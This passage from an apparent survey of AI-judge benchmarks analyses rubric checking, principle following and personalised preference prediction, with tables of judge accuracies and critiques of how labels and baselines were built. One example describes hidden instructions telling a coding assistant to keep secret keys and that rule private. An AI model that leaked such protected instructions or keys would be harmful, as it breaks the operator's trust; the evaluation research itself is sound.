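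Yu and colleagues report a notably lower score when the principle made length and correctness equally important, and they compare this with how ordinary reward models struggle with conflicting signals. The lower score may also partly reflect obedience to the principle's wording. The principle ends with "Worst responses are short and concise," which counts against the correct answer in every hard pair, so a model that took this sentence literally would choose the wrong answer.

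The wording also matters for the earlier result that listing two objectives without ranking them sometimes worked worse than asking for good answers. The paper's table of principles lists the objectives as "accurate and detailed", but its discussion says "accurate and concise". With the second wording, both objectives favour the short correct answer, so a lower score would be a real failure. The table seems more likely to show the prompt used. The best-performing principle added that a correct, concise answer always beats an incorrect, detailed one, which is almost exactly RM-Bench's own labelling rule.

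*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on a longer list of criteria in order of priority. Its benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, has 2,000 pairs of answers that either summarize a supplied text or respond to questions about it. The judge first checks whether either answer refuses to respond, and whether it is right to. If neither refuses, the judge should choose the answer more faithful to the text, breaking ties by completeness and then by conciseness.

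Eight sets of pairs, about equal in size, cover these steps. Two sets concern refusals, one with questions that can be answered from the text and one with questions that cannot. Faithfulness, completeness and conciseness have two sets each, one for questions and one for summaries. Some pairs come from existing human ratings, and language models wrote or altered answers for the others. For example, a model made an answer less complete by removing some points and expanding others to keep the length about the same, and made one less concise by inserting quotations from the text.

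In one faithfulness pair, the question is who has the first pick in the NBA draft. Both answers say the Minnesota Timberwolves won it in 2015, but the second repeats itself and adds a claim about the Los Angeles Lakers that the text does not support. A judge that prioritized the amount of information might choose the second answer. Similarly, across the two refusal sets, a judge that always prefers a substantive answer would get every answerable question right and every unanswerable one wrong.

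OpenAI's o1 was the best of the 20 models, with a position-consistent accuracy of 55.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. SFRJudge-70B, a model trained for judging, scored 51.4%. On single verdicts, o1's average accuracy could be anywhere from 55% to 78%. Xu and colleagues also found that giving judges more computation during evaluation could make them less accurate.

These scores depend on whether the judge can work out which answer is more faithful, sometimes from a text of nearly 10,000 tokens, and whether it can then apply the order of priority. Pan and colleagues' TradeoffBench tests only whether the judge can apply the rule, because it gives the judge the result for each criterion. Adding these results to ContextualJudgeBench would show how many of o1's errors came from misreading the text and how many from using the wrong order.

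ContextualJudgeBench also keeps the criteria in the same order for every pair, so a judge could learn that order as a fixed preference. Reordering the criteria would test whether the judge follows the order it is given. Suppose two answers are faithful, but one is more complete and the other is more concise. The more complete answer should win under the benchmark's order, and the more concise one should win if conciseness comes before completeness. The verdict should stay the same when the two swapped criteria favor the same answer or when the answers tie on both.

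## Checking answers against a rubric written for one task

ContextualJudgeBench applies one list of criteria to every pair. A rubric written for a single task can name the facts, numbers and limits that matter for that task alone. The judge decides item by item, and a program adds up the decisions. If item k has weight w_k and the judge's decision j_k is 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", the score of answer y is

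$$s(y) = \sum_k w_k\, j_k(y)$$

Suppose a building manager asks a chatbot for a notice that the water will be off on Tuesday morning. Answer A is plain and has 45 words. Answer B is warmer and better laid out, but it has 72 words and doesn't name the floors affected.

| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the date and hours | 30 | Met | Met |
| Names the floors affected | 25 | Met | Not met |
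| Advises tenants to store water | 20 | Not met | Met |
| Stays under 60 words | 15 | Met | Not met |
| Gives a phone number | 10 | Not met | Met |
| Correct score | | 70 | 60 |

Now suppose the judge wrongly decides that B stays under 60 words. B's score rises to 75 and B beats A, although nine of the ten decisions are right. A single error reverses the ranking if it lowers the better answer's score or raises the worse one's, and the item's weight exceeds the gap between the two scores. Here the gap is 10 points, and five of the ten possible single errors would reverse the order.

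BiGGen Bench (2024) was an early benchmark that used language models to grade responses against criteria specific to each prompt. HealthBench and PaperBench, both from 2025, have longer rubrics. PaperBench uses its rubrics to grade AI agents' attempts to reproduce machine-learning papers. HealthBench checks its grader's decisions against those of physicians, and PaperBench checks judges with a separate test called JudgeEval. Each check covers a single field. The 2026 benchmarks cover more kinds of task and compare many judges on the same items.

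### Deciding one item at a time

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,486 cases, each with an instruction, an answer and one rubric item. (A different team, also cited as Pan and colleagues, made TradeoffBench.) The rubric items come from existing instruction-following benchmarks, whose makers wrote or checked the items by hand. Nine open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters wrote the answers, and the researchers did not ask them to make deliberate mistakes.

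AI judges set the labels in three steps. Four judges first graded all the items in each rubric in one call, and the researchers dropped every item on which all four agreed. The four then graded each remaining item in a separate call. If they agreed this time, the item went into the Easy set with their verdict as its gold label. If they still disagreed, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four judges' explanations and gave their own verdicts. Items on which these two agreed went into the Hard set, and the researchers discarded the rest. This left 2,034 Easy and 1,452 Hard items.

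The main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met items that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet items that it marks as unmet. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%, no matter how common that verdict is among the gold labels.

| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | not reported | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not reported | 83.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
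| GPT-5.1 | not reported | 72.3% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not reported | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2% | not reported |

How the researchers chose the items affects the scores in the Hard column. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four judges whose disagreements defined the set. At least one of the four was wrong on each Hard item, so their average accuracy during selection could not exceed 75%, however good they were on ordinary items. Claude's low score is therefore partly a result of the selection, just as LLMBar's filter lowered ChatGPT's. GPT-4o was not one of the four, so its fall from 84.4% to 56.0% is better evidence of a real weakness. o3 scored high, but it helped set the labels it was later tested on. Gemini 3 Pro scored almost as well without having helped set them.

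Two people labelled a sample of 160 items and agreed with the AI labels on 85% of them. If the Hard labels are no more accurate than that, a perfect judge would score only about 85% on them, and the two best models may already be close to that limit.

Judges differ in which kinds of items they get wrong. Across both sets, GPT-4o was right on 61.3% of items about the order of elements in an answer, such as a list by publication date, while gpt-oss-120b was right on 94.7%. Both judges wrote an explanation before each verdict. GPT-4o probably failed to check each position carefully, since whether a list runs from oldest to newest is hardly a matter of taste. Accuracy on items about keeping to a persona was below average for three of the four judges that Pan, Lin and colleagues compared by item type. These items are more likely to be borderline, because people can reasonably disagree about whether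 a reply sounds like a shy 11-year-old.

Judges scored higher when they graded each rubric item in a separate call. With written reasoning in both conditions, GPT-4.1 scored 70.4% when it graded a whole rubric at once and 82.2% when it graded one item per call. But GPT-4.1 was also one of the four labelling judges. An Easy item is defined as one where GPT-4.1 agreed with the gold label in a separate call, after the four judges had disagreed when grading the whole rubric, so the comparison favours separate calls. Qwen2.5-32B's smaller gain, from 69.9% to 77.4%, is a fairer estimate of the benefit because that model had no part in the labelling.

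The choice of judge can also change a benchmark's results. Pan, Lin and colleagues had three judges grade the same answers from one small model. When the judges received whole checklists and gave no reasoning, GPT-4o gave the model 80% and GPT-5.1 gave it 55%. When the judges graded each checklist item in a separate call and gave reasoning, the three scores ranged from 62% to 74%.

### Long reports and coding sessions

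Evidence for a rubric item is harder to find in longer outputs. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, introduced RuVerBench to test this. It has 1,615 items for research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, and 843 items for records of AI agents working on software, averaging 49,400 tokens. A coding item might require the agent to read each file before editing it, so the judge has to follow the whole session.

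Two groups of people, one hired and one internal, independently labelled the full benchmark. They agreed on 90.4% of the items (kappa 0.81), and the researchers resolved the rest by going back to the evidence. The researchers had already removed about 6% of the source items as ambiguous or impossible to verify. For example, an item that requires the "most up-to-date" information has no fixed answer unless it names a date or source.

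| Judge | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Median of 18 judges | 90.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The scores are balanced accuracies, averaged over four categories of item in each domain. The best judge in each domain scores about as well as the human annotators, although the comparison slightly favours the annotators because their own labels were used to produce the final labels. A typical judge does well on reports but gets about one in five coding items wrong.

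Categories about logic and facts were the hardest for reports. For coding, Peng and colleagues identify tool use and project rules as the main difficulties. The differences between individual coding categories are less certain than scores with decimal places make them look. Only 145 of the 843 coding items are unmet, and about 90 of the 843 are in the planning category. If unmet items are spread evenly, planning has about 15, and changing the verdict on one of them moves the category score by about three points.

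The researchers read the wrong verdicts of several frontier models and found two main kinds of mistake. In both, the judge applied a different criterion from the one it was given. Judges were sometimes too lenient, accepting partial evidence for the whole requirement. Qwen3.5-27B passed a table row that lacked the study title and a required statistic because the row contained other relevant details. Judges were also sometimes too strict, adding requirements of their own. One item about software that suggests code concerned filters for matches with public code. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer that described those filters because the answer did not explicitly call them a necessary mitigation.

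Strong judges make these mistakes on mostly different items. The wrong verdicts of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview overlapped by 16.1% on average for reports and 20.6% for coding. The low overlap is evidence that the judges are wrong, since faulty gold labels would tend to make all three look wrong on the same items. Peng and colleagues also compare ways of prompting and combining judges on a fifth of the benchmark.

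### Partial compliance and repeated verdicts

The judges in RubricEval and RuVerBench must answer yes or no. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) adds the label "partial" and tests whether verdicts stay the same under harmless changes. Its 141 instructions, with 653 items in total, were taken from two older sets of complex instructions. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the answers, because stronger models would have met nearly every item.

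Human annotators labelled 555 items "yes", 65 "no" and 33 "partial", so a judge that always answers "yes" would be 85% accurate. Lee and colleagues also report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three labels. The same judge would have a macro-F1 of about 0.31, because its F1 is 0.92 for "yes" and zero for the other two labels. They tested seven judges, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that judges that performed well overall did not always detect the rarer labels as reliably. Those labels matter most to a developer who uses a judge to find faults. With only 33 "partial" items, though, comparisons between judges on that label are rough.

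In one example, the instruction asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter e. The answer is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." It meets the rubric items on length and grammar but fails the one that bans the letter e. One altered version swaps the two sentences, and another replaces "glows" with "shimmers" and "still" with "tranquil". The labels for all three items stay the same, so the judge's verdicts should too. Annotators checked 282 altered answers and kept the 201 that preserved every label. Lee and colleagues also reworded the judge's prompt.

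To measure random variation, they ran each judge five times on identical input and counted an item as inconsistent if any two verdicts differed. This is a strict standard. If a judge gives its usual verdict with probability 95% and one other verdict the rest of the time, the chance of at least one difference is

$$1 - 0.95^5 - 0.05^5 \approx 23\%$$

More accurate judges were not always more consistent. Reasoning raised accuracy but didn't always make verdicts more stable.

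### From decisions to rankings

A reward in training has to rank several answers. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 842 instructions, each with a checklist of about five items. The same model wrote all eight answers to a given instruction, which keeps differences in writing ability small. The researchers kept 6,011 answers from 16 models. Programs labelled the items that code could check. Two people labelled the rest, and a third settled disagreements.

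The benchmark ranks one answer above another only if it meets every item that the other meets, and at least one more. The higher-ranked answer would therefore score higher under any positive weights on the items. The benchmark would not rank the two notices about the water supply, because each meets an item that the other misses. For each instruction, the ranked pairs form a graph with an average of 11 pairs, and the judge's scores should follow its order.

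| Judge | F1 on met items | F1 on unmet items | Kendall's tau with checklist | Kendall's tau without checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.61 | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

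The first column barely distinguishes the judges. Answers meet 74.6% of the items, so a judge that marked every item as met would have an F1 of about 0.85 on met items, roughly the same as Llama's. The judges differ much more in how well they find unmet items. Half of the 14 models tested with checklists had a tau of 0.31 or less.

A judge can rank answers poorly even when most of its decisions on individual rubric items are correct. Suppose two answers should get the same verdict on four items of a five-item rubric, and only the better answer meets the fifth. If a judge decides each item correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors and equal weights, it will rank the pair correctly in 66% of cases, give both answers the same score in 26%, and reverse them in 8%. Errors on the four shared items can cancel out the difference on the fifth. Real judges may rank more accurately than this,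 because making the same mistake about both answers leaves the gap between their scores unchanged.

Judges were generally better at checking numbers and format than style or the demands of a social situation. They also did worse when an instruction had branches, a sequence of steps or more items, and when a stronger model wrote the answers. Wen and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no labels may not suit situations and style, where an answer can be suitable to some degree. RubricEval's results differ somewhat on format, where three of the four judges scored below their own overall accuracy, one by only 0.1 points. This may be because RubricEval discards every item that its four labelling judges found easy.

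Wen and colleagues also report that judges that score higher on their benchmark tend to choose better among new answers.

### Applying a rubric and writing one

A judge can apply a good rubric well and still write a poor one. The last column of the previous table combines these two abilities, because a judge without a checklist has to find the requirements in the instruction before checking them. Finding them is difficult when instructions conflict. Some cases in IF-RewardBench come from a benchmark in which the user's request often contradicts the developer's system prompt, and the system prompt should take priority. Fourteen of the 16 judges that Wen and colleagues tested on these cases without a checklist had a negative tau. GLM-4.6 scored −0.57, so it usually preferred the answer that obeyed the user. On all instructions with system prompts, DeepSeek-V3.2's tau rose from 0.21 without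 a checklist to 0.42 with one. It could often tell whether an answer met a given requirement, but was less able to work out which requirement took priority.

*RubricBench* separates the two abilities more directly, by comparing the verdicts a judge gives with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself and with one written by people. It has 1,147 pairs of answers from existing preference data, chosen to be difficult. In some, the rejected answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one or has better formatting. People wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no items for each instruction without seeing the answers.

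| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |

Scores below 50% in the first column are plausible for a set that favours pairs with attractive wrong answers. Comparing the first two columns doesn't isolate the effect of the rubric, because the judge without a rubric also gave its verdict without reasoning. The last two columns differ only in the source of the rubric, and the difference is 22 to 28 points for every judge in the table, so these judges were limited more by the lack of a good rubric than by an inability to apply one.

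In one pair, the user asks "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The judge's own rubric rewards a correct calculation, so the judge applies it accurately but wrongly prefers an answer that assumes 3%. Safety pairs show the same problem on a larger scale. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 31.3% on them using rubrics it generated with one method and 95.0% using human rubrics, which state when an answer should refuse.

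The researchers also compared generated rubrics with human ones. Five generation methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human items, and 54% to 76% of the generated items matched no human item. The researchers call this unmatched share a "hallucination rate", which is too harsh, because a sensible item can be missing from the human list. Generating more rubrics did not help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy fell slightly from 48.0% with four to 46.8% with 32. Adding human items did help Gemini 3 Flash, which improved from 75.4% with two items to 85.3% with eight.

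In some cases, these scores still underrate a judge's ability to apply a rubric, because the gold label is the preferred answer in the original data, not the result of adding up the human rubric items. In one pair, both answers met every item, so the judge had to choose on some other basis. In another, the judge picked the answer that met more items, and the researchers objected that it had missed an essential one, though counting items is reasonable when the list has no weights.

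| Test | What the judge receives | Source of the labels | Ability tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricEval | One item | AI judges | Applying an item |
| RuVerBench | One item | People | Applying an item to a long output |
| MCJudgeBench | A list of items | People | Applying a list consistently |
| IF-RewardBench, with checklist | A list of items | People and programs | Applying a list and ranking by it |
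| IF-RewardBench, without checklist | The instruction only | People and programs | Finding and applying the requirements |
| *RubricBench*, human rubric | A list of items | Existing preference data | Applying a list to choose an answer |
| *RubricBench*, own rubric | The instruction only | Existing preference data | Writing and applying a list |

### Whether the item decided the verdict

Accuracy on single rubric items mostly measures whether a judge can detect the property named in the item, so a low score does not prove that the judge ignores the items. Unlike the rubric benchmarks here, TradeoffBench supplies the facts, so the judge does not have to detect them.

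High accuracy does not prove that a judge follows the items either, because good answers tend to meet more of them. Suppose the strong answers in a test have 100 items, of which 90 are met, and the weak answers have another 100, of which 40 are met. A judge forms an impression of each answer, marks every item as met for the strong ones, and marks every item as unmet for the weak ones. It finds 90 of the 130 met items and 60 of the 70 unmet ones. Its balanced accuracy is

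$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{90}{130} + \frac{60}{70}\right) \approx 77\%$$

That score is close to the median for coding on RuVerBench, although this judge never reads an item. The real judges may well earn their scores by reading the items, but balanced accuracy alone cannot rule out that they ignore them. A criterion-blind baseline would have to predict each verdict from the quality of the answer. Bagaria and colleagues found a different shortcut when they predicted verdicts from the text of the item.

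In some errors, judges do seem to apply a general standard instead of the rubric item. In an example that Peng and colleagues condensed from a real case, hidden instructions forbid a coding assistant to reveal secret keys or to mention that rule. A user asks for a key, and the assistant refuses by citing the rule. The reply fails the item, which requires only that the assistant keep its hidden instructions out of its reply. The judge marked the item as met because the assistant had refused to reveal the key. In another case, the item required replies in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English. Both verdicts would be sensible if the judges had been asked about something other than the item. The judges' explanations may not reflect how they reached their verdicts, but DeepSeek V4 Pro is unlikely to have misidentified the language, since a model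 of its size can tell English from Chinese.

Researchers could detect such a judge using existing labels. They could take answers that meet some items and fail others, and compute balanced accuracy within each answer. The judge in the calculation above would score exactly 50%, because it gives all items of an answer the same verdict. MCJudgeBench and IF-RewardBench have labels for every item of an answer, so they are suitable for this test. RubricEval is less suitable because it averages fewer than two items per instruction.

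It would also help to compare how often a judge wrongly passes an unmet item when the rest of the answer is good and when it is bad. If overall quality has no influence, the two rates should be similar for items of equal difficulty. Equal difficulty is hard to arrange, because strong writers tend to make subtler mistakes. The rankings in IF-RewardBench are not much use for this comparison, because Wen and colleagues told annotators to remove pairs in which the losing answer was better written or differed greatly in style. That made the labels more reliable, but those were the pairs in which a judge's general impression would have misled it.

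Editing an answer avoids the problem of unequal difficulty. A researcher could add spelling mistakes to the longer water notice and check that the verdict on its phone number stays the same, much as Hu and colleagues did with summaries. Or the edit could change the item's correct verdict and little else. Pan, Lin and colleagues made 253 such pairs to check their labelling method. GPT-4.1 changed each answer as little as possible so that it no longer met a rubric item, or newly met one, and people verified the result. The published figures for this set score each verdict separately. As with reversal pairs, the share of pairs with both verdicts right would better measure how far the item decides the verdict.

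## Judging by a user's persona or stated preferences

The criterion can also be a particular person's preference, in which case the correct verdict is the answer that person would choose. The judge has to infer this from information about the person, which may be a preference stated in their own words, a record of their earlier choices or a demographic profile. Researchers often call this information a persona.

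### How far the information settles the choice

Suppose a user asks how to take up running. Answer A gives three sentences of advice, and answer B gives an eight-week plan. The three kinds of information differ in how much they reveal about the choice:

- **Stated preference.** The user has written "Keep it short." Answer A should win.
- **Past choices.** The user picked the shorter answer in four of five earlier comparisons. Answer A is likely to win, although those answers may also have been better in other ways.
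- **Demographic profile.** The user is a 34-year-old nurse from Leeds, which favours neither answer.

Incomplete information limits even a perfect judge. Take everyone who would look the same to the judge, and let p be the share of them who choose A. The judge does best by picking the more popular answer, which is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). The highest possible accuracy on a whole test is the average of this over its cases:

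$$C = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(p,\ 1-p)\right]$$

If 95% of people who ask for short answers choose A, a judge that knows only that preference can predict at most 95% of their choices correctly. If 55% of nurses of a certain age choose A, a judge that knows only their job and age can reach at most 55%, so it can get 45% of these users wrong even when it uses the profile correctly.

Whether a stated preference or a persona is more useful to a judge can depend on the question. A preference for short answers does not help the judge choose between two short answers, while a profile that names the user's political party may be almost enough to predict their answer to a survey question about tax.

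### Stated preferences and personal rubrics

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), an early study of training chatbots for users who disagree, used six preferences in three opposed pairs. An answer could suit a schoolchild or a PhD student, be concise or very informative, and be friendly or unfriendly. Taking one preference from each pair gives eight types of user. GPT-4 stood in for a real user by choosing between two answers based on one preference at a time.

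The personal preferences affected GPT-4's judgments. A chatbot trained on general preferences came first when GPT-4 judged by general helpfulness, but had the lowest average win rate of six methods, at 43.6%, when GPT-4 judged by the personal preferences. Crowdworkers who judged by the personal preferences disagreed with GPT-4 about which training method was best. The paper does not report a judge's accuracy with and without the preference.

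*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later used this dataset to test reward models. The majority choice of its six simulated users matched each user's own choice only 51% to 59% of the time, so a generic preference is almost useless for predicting individual choices, as with reversal pairs. On a set of Reddit summaries judged by five people, the majority matched each person 81% to 87% of the time. The researchers define the room for personalisation as the gap between a generic model's accuracy and the user's own consistency. They doubt that people's consistency exceeds 90%, which would leave at most 3 to 9 points of room on the summaries.

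*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a much clearer comparison for a criterion specific to one user. It uses 2,830 questions from an existing dataset, each with a short rubric of what that user wanted to learn. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to satisfy the rubric and another to avoid it. Human annotators rated the first kind 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 on the rubric and the second about 1.5.

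The best model reached 75.9% on the benchmark in a test that gave models no information about the user, and the same model did far better once it had the user's rubric. Ma and colleagues present the 75.9%, their headline result, as a sign that models struggle with personalisation, but it is a baseline for judging without the user's criteria.

| Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Without user information | With profile and true rubric | Corrected score |
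|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and entertainment | 72.4% | 97.8% | 0.92 |
| Lifestyle | 75.9% | 99.1% | 0.96 |
| Society and culture | 75.5% | 98.6% | 0.94 |

These corrected scores are far above RewardAnything's 0.44 on RABench. The task may be unusually easy for this judge because it wrote both answers from the same rubric and deliberately made only one of them meet it.

As on RABench and PrincipleBench, the baseline is high partly because many of the criteria are things that most readers want. In one case about a problem at work, the rubric rewards communication with a supervisor, and the answer that avoids the subject is worse advice even without the rubric. Ma and colleagues describe both the chosen and rejected answers as high quality, which is fair, but the rejected ones were less helpful on average, scoring 4.3 to 4.6 across the three domains compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones.

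### Past choices and conversations

A user's history contains evidence of what they want, but reward models may be unable to use it in raw form. Ma and colleagues gave general reward models up to ten of a user's earlier questions, with the user's explanations of them, and the models became less accurate than with no profile. They then trained a separate model to predict a rubric from the history. Judges given this rubric regained the lost accuracy and often did better than with no profile.

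Models trained to use a profile gained little from having one. GPO, a method that learns from examples of a person's or group's preferences, averaged 64.0% without a persona summary and 66.1% with one when built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, it averaged 64.3% without the summary and 65.3% with it.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similarly named benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, built from real people's choices. It covers 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 723 participants in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. The researchers kept only users with at least five comparisons, prompts that GPT-4o-mini rated as suitable for personalisation, and pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed.

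The SynthesizeMe method has a language model guess which answer a user chose and explain why. It discards the explanations that led to wrong guesses and keeps the set that best predicts other choices by the same user. The model writes a short persona from these explanations. The method then picks a few of the user's past choices to show the judge as examples.

| What the model received | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
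|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B judge, nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Same judge, demographic profile | not available | 53.9% |
| Same judge, written persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Same judge, selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Fine-tuned 70B reward model, nothing about the user | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| Fine-tuned 70B reward model, written persona | 72.2% | 64.0% |

Showing the judge a user's past choices raised its accuracy by 5.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 on PRISM, while the written persona alone did not help this model. Part of the gain may not be personal, because examples from any user could teach the judge what people on the site tend to like. Giving the judge another user's past choices would test this, since any gain that depends on the user's own preferences should then disappear.

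The fine-tuned reward model beat every personalised AI judge in the table without knowing which user it was judging for. It was trained on many other comparisons from the two platforms, and adding personas changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point, well within the margin of error. The AI judges started near chance partly because the benchmark keeps only pairs on which such judges disagreed. That disagreement did not mean that users disagreed, because a better generic model could still predict many of the users' choices.

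Stronger general models show a similar pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.1% on the Chatbot Arena pairs without any user information and 66.4% with SynthesizeMe. On PRISM, SynthesizeMe raised its score from 56.5% to 57.8%. Ryan and colleagues suspect that Gemini's training included the public Chatbot Arena data.

*PersRM-R1* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter reward model that judges from a few personal examples scored 93.8% and 94.6% on two test sets, compared with 67.8% and 69.2% for an ordinary reward model of the same size. The two models were also trained differently, so the gap does not measure how much the examples contributed.

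Rich context did not help in a harder setting. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a study of AI tools that write research reports, tested whether four AI judges could predict if a user would like or dislike an output. The judges received the same context as the users, including the users' papers, and six worked examples. The test had two liked outputs for every disliked one, so always answering "like" would be right two thirds of the time, and none of the judges did better than that.

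### Demographic profiles

PRISM is a common source of labels for this work because it links each person's choices to information about that person. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 1,500 participants, including census-representative samples from the UK and the US. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the data, participants first gave their demographic details and wrote two to five sentences on how an AI should behave. They then wrote their own prompts and rated answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

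Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, tested whether AI judges could predict such choices from a profile. For PRISM, the profile listed nine facts, such as age, country and religion, and left out what the participants had written about AI. A second test, OpinionQA, used answers to US opinion surveys. In a third, the judge used demographic details and personality scores to work out which of two essays about a news story a person had written. The labels in the last two tests are survey answers and essay authorship, not preferences between chatbot answers.

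| GPT-4 | No profile | Religion only | Full profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 68.5% | 72.7% | 72.8% |
| OpinionQA | 57.5% | 58.8% | 63.5% |
| Essays | 49.8% | not tested | 59.1% |

(The religion column comes from the paper's counts of correct verdicts. The paper's appendix credits the no-profile figures to Command R+, but the full-profile figures beside them match its main results for GPT-4.)

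Accuracy alone doesn't show how well GPT-4 used the profile. Its accuracy was lowest on the essays, where the profile helped most, and highest on PRISM, where the profile added only 4.3 points. Even that gain is doubtful, because religion alone produced almost all of it, and religion seems unlikely to have determined so many preferences between chatbot answers. The change in the prompt or random variation between runs could also explain the gain.

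On OpinionQA the other facts did matter, since GPT-4 scored almost five points higher with the full profile than with religion alone. But GPT-4 without a profile may be too weak a baseline. The test used 15 questions with 200 respondents each, and a model that always picked the most popular answer to each question might score much higher than 57.5%. If the average split were 65 to 35, it would score 65% and beat GPT-4 with the full profile.

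GPT-4 got its highest score, 94.6%, on a fourth test, which used Reddit posts. The judge had to decide which of two posts came from a person with a given profile, and the correct post was chosen to reveal something in that profile. Dong and colleagues compare this to recognising what a text implies, which involves little prediction of personal taste.

### When a low score shows a failure to follow

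The argument from a low score to a failure of following has three premises:

- The label records what the user would choose.
- The information given to the judge is enough to determine that choice.
- A judge that used the information would be able to work out the choice.

If all three premises hold, a wrong verdict means the judge did not use the information properly. The premise about labels is strongest when users chose for themselves, as in PRISM, although people do not always make the same choice twice. Dong and colleagues excluded many close calls by removing pairs whose ratings differed by 10 points or less out of 100.

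Demographic profiles often contain too little information to predict a user's preferences. Dong and colleagues call this problem persona sparsity and give the example that knowing someone is a doctor reveals little about their favourite drink. To test how much a profile reveals, they asked 30 people to predict 300 of the OpinionQA answers from the same profiles GPT-4 was given. The majority vote of three people was correct in 63.3% of cases, and GPT-4 was correct in 62.3%. This makes a weakness specific to GPT-4 an unlikely explanation for its low score. Better predictions from these profiles may still be possible, because the people and GPT-4 may have lacked the same knowledge about public opinion.

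The corrected score can take the ceiling into account:

$$\frac{A-B}{C-B}$$

On OpinionQA, GPT-4's accuracy A was 63.5% with the profile, and the baseline B was 57.5%. If profiles fully determined people's answers, the ceiling C would be 100% and the score, (A − B)/(C − B), would be 0.14. If the ceiling were 70%, the score would be 0.48. The same accuracy could mean that GPT-4 used a small part of the available information or about half of it. Estimating C would require many people with the same profile, but few people share the same ten-fact profile.

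A judge can also have enough information but be unable to interpret it, as happened when the reward models were given raw histories. When a judge is given the true rubric, all three premises nearly hold on Personalized RewardBench, so a low score would be good evidence that the judge fails to follow its criteria. Gemini 3 Flash did not score low in that setting.

### Ties and stated confidence

A judge should be able to indicate when it lacks information. Dong and colleagues first gave the models the option of a tie, but the models rarely used it. They then asked the models to rate their certainty from 1 to 100, reserving the highest range for cases where the profile gives direct, explicit evidence. They used 80 as the threshold for a confident verdict.

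| GPT-4 | Confident verdicts | Accuracy when confident | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 12% | 91% | 70% |
| OpinionQA | 16% | 80% | 60% |
| Essays | 1% | 100% (4 of 4) | 59% |

A developer could use only the confident verdicts, but would then have no verdict in more than four fifths of cases. How well the method works also depends on the model. GPT-3.5 was confident on 97% of the OpinionQA cases and no more accurate on those than on the rest.

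A judge can be confident for reasons other than the user's profile. When GPT-4 was given only a respondent's religion, the number of confident verdicts on OpinionQA fell from 480 to 10, as it should. On PRISM it fell only from 120 to 92, and 88% of those 92 were still correct. Dong and colleagues explain that many PRISM pairs contain one answer that is much better for any user. Keeping only confident verdicts therefore raises accuracy on PRISM by selecting pairs where the user's identity hardly matters. Running the same pairs without a profile would show how much of the 91% is generic preference.

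### Outdated preferences and stereotypes

*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can tell if a chatbot has used a user's history correctly, too little or too much. The judge sees the conversation and one response. In one of the 403 scenarios, the user first wants online-only options and later changes to a hybrid preference, so a good response follows the new preference.

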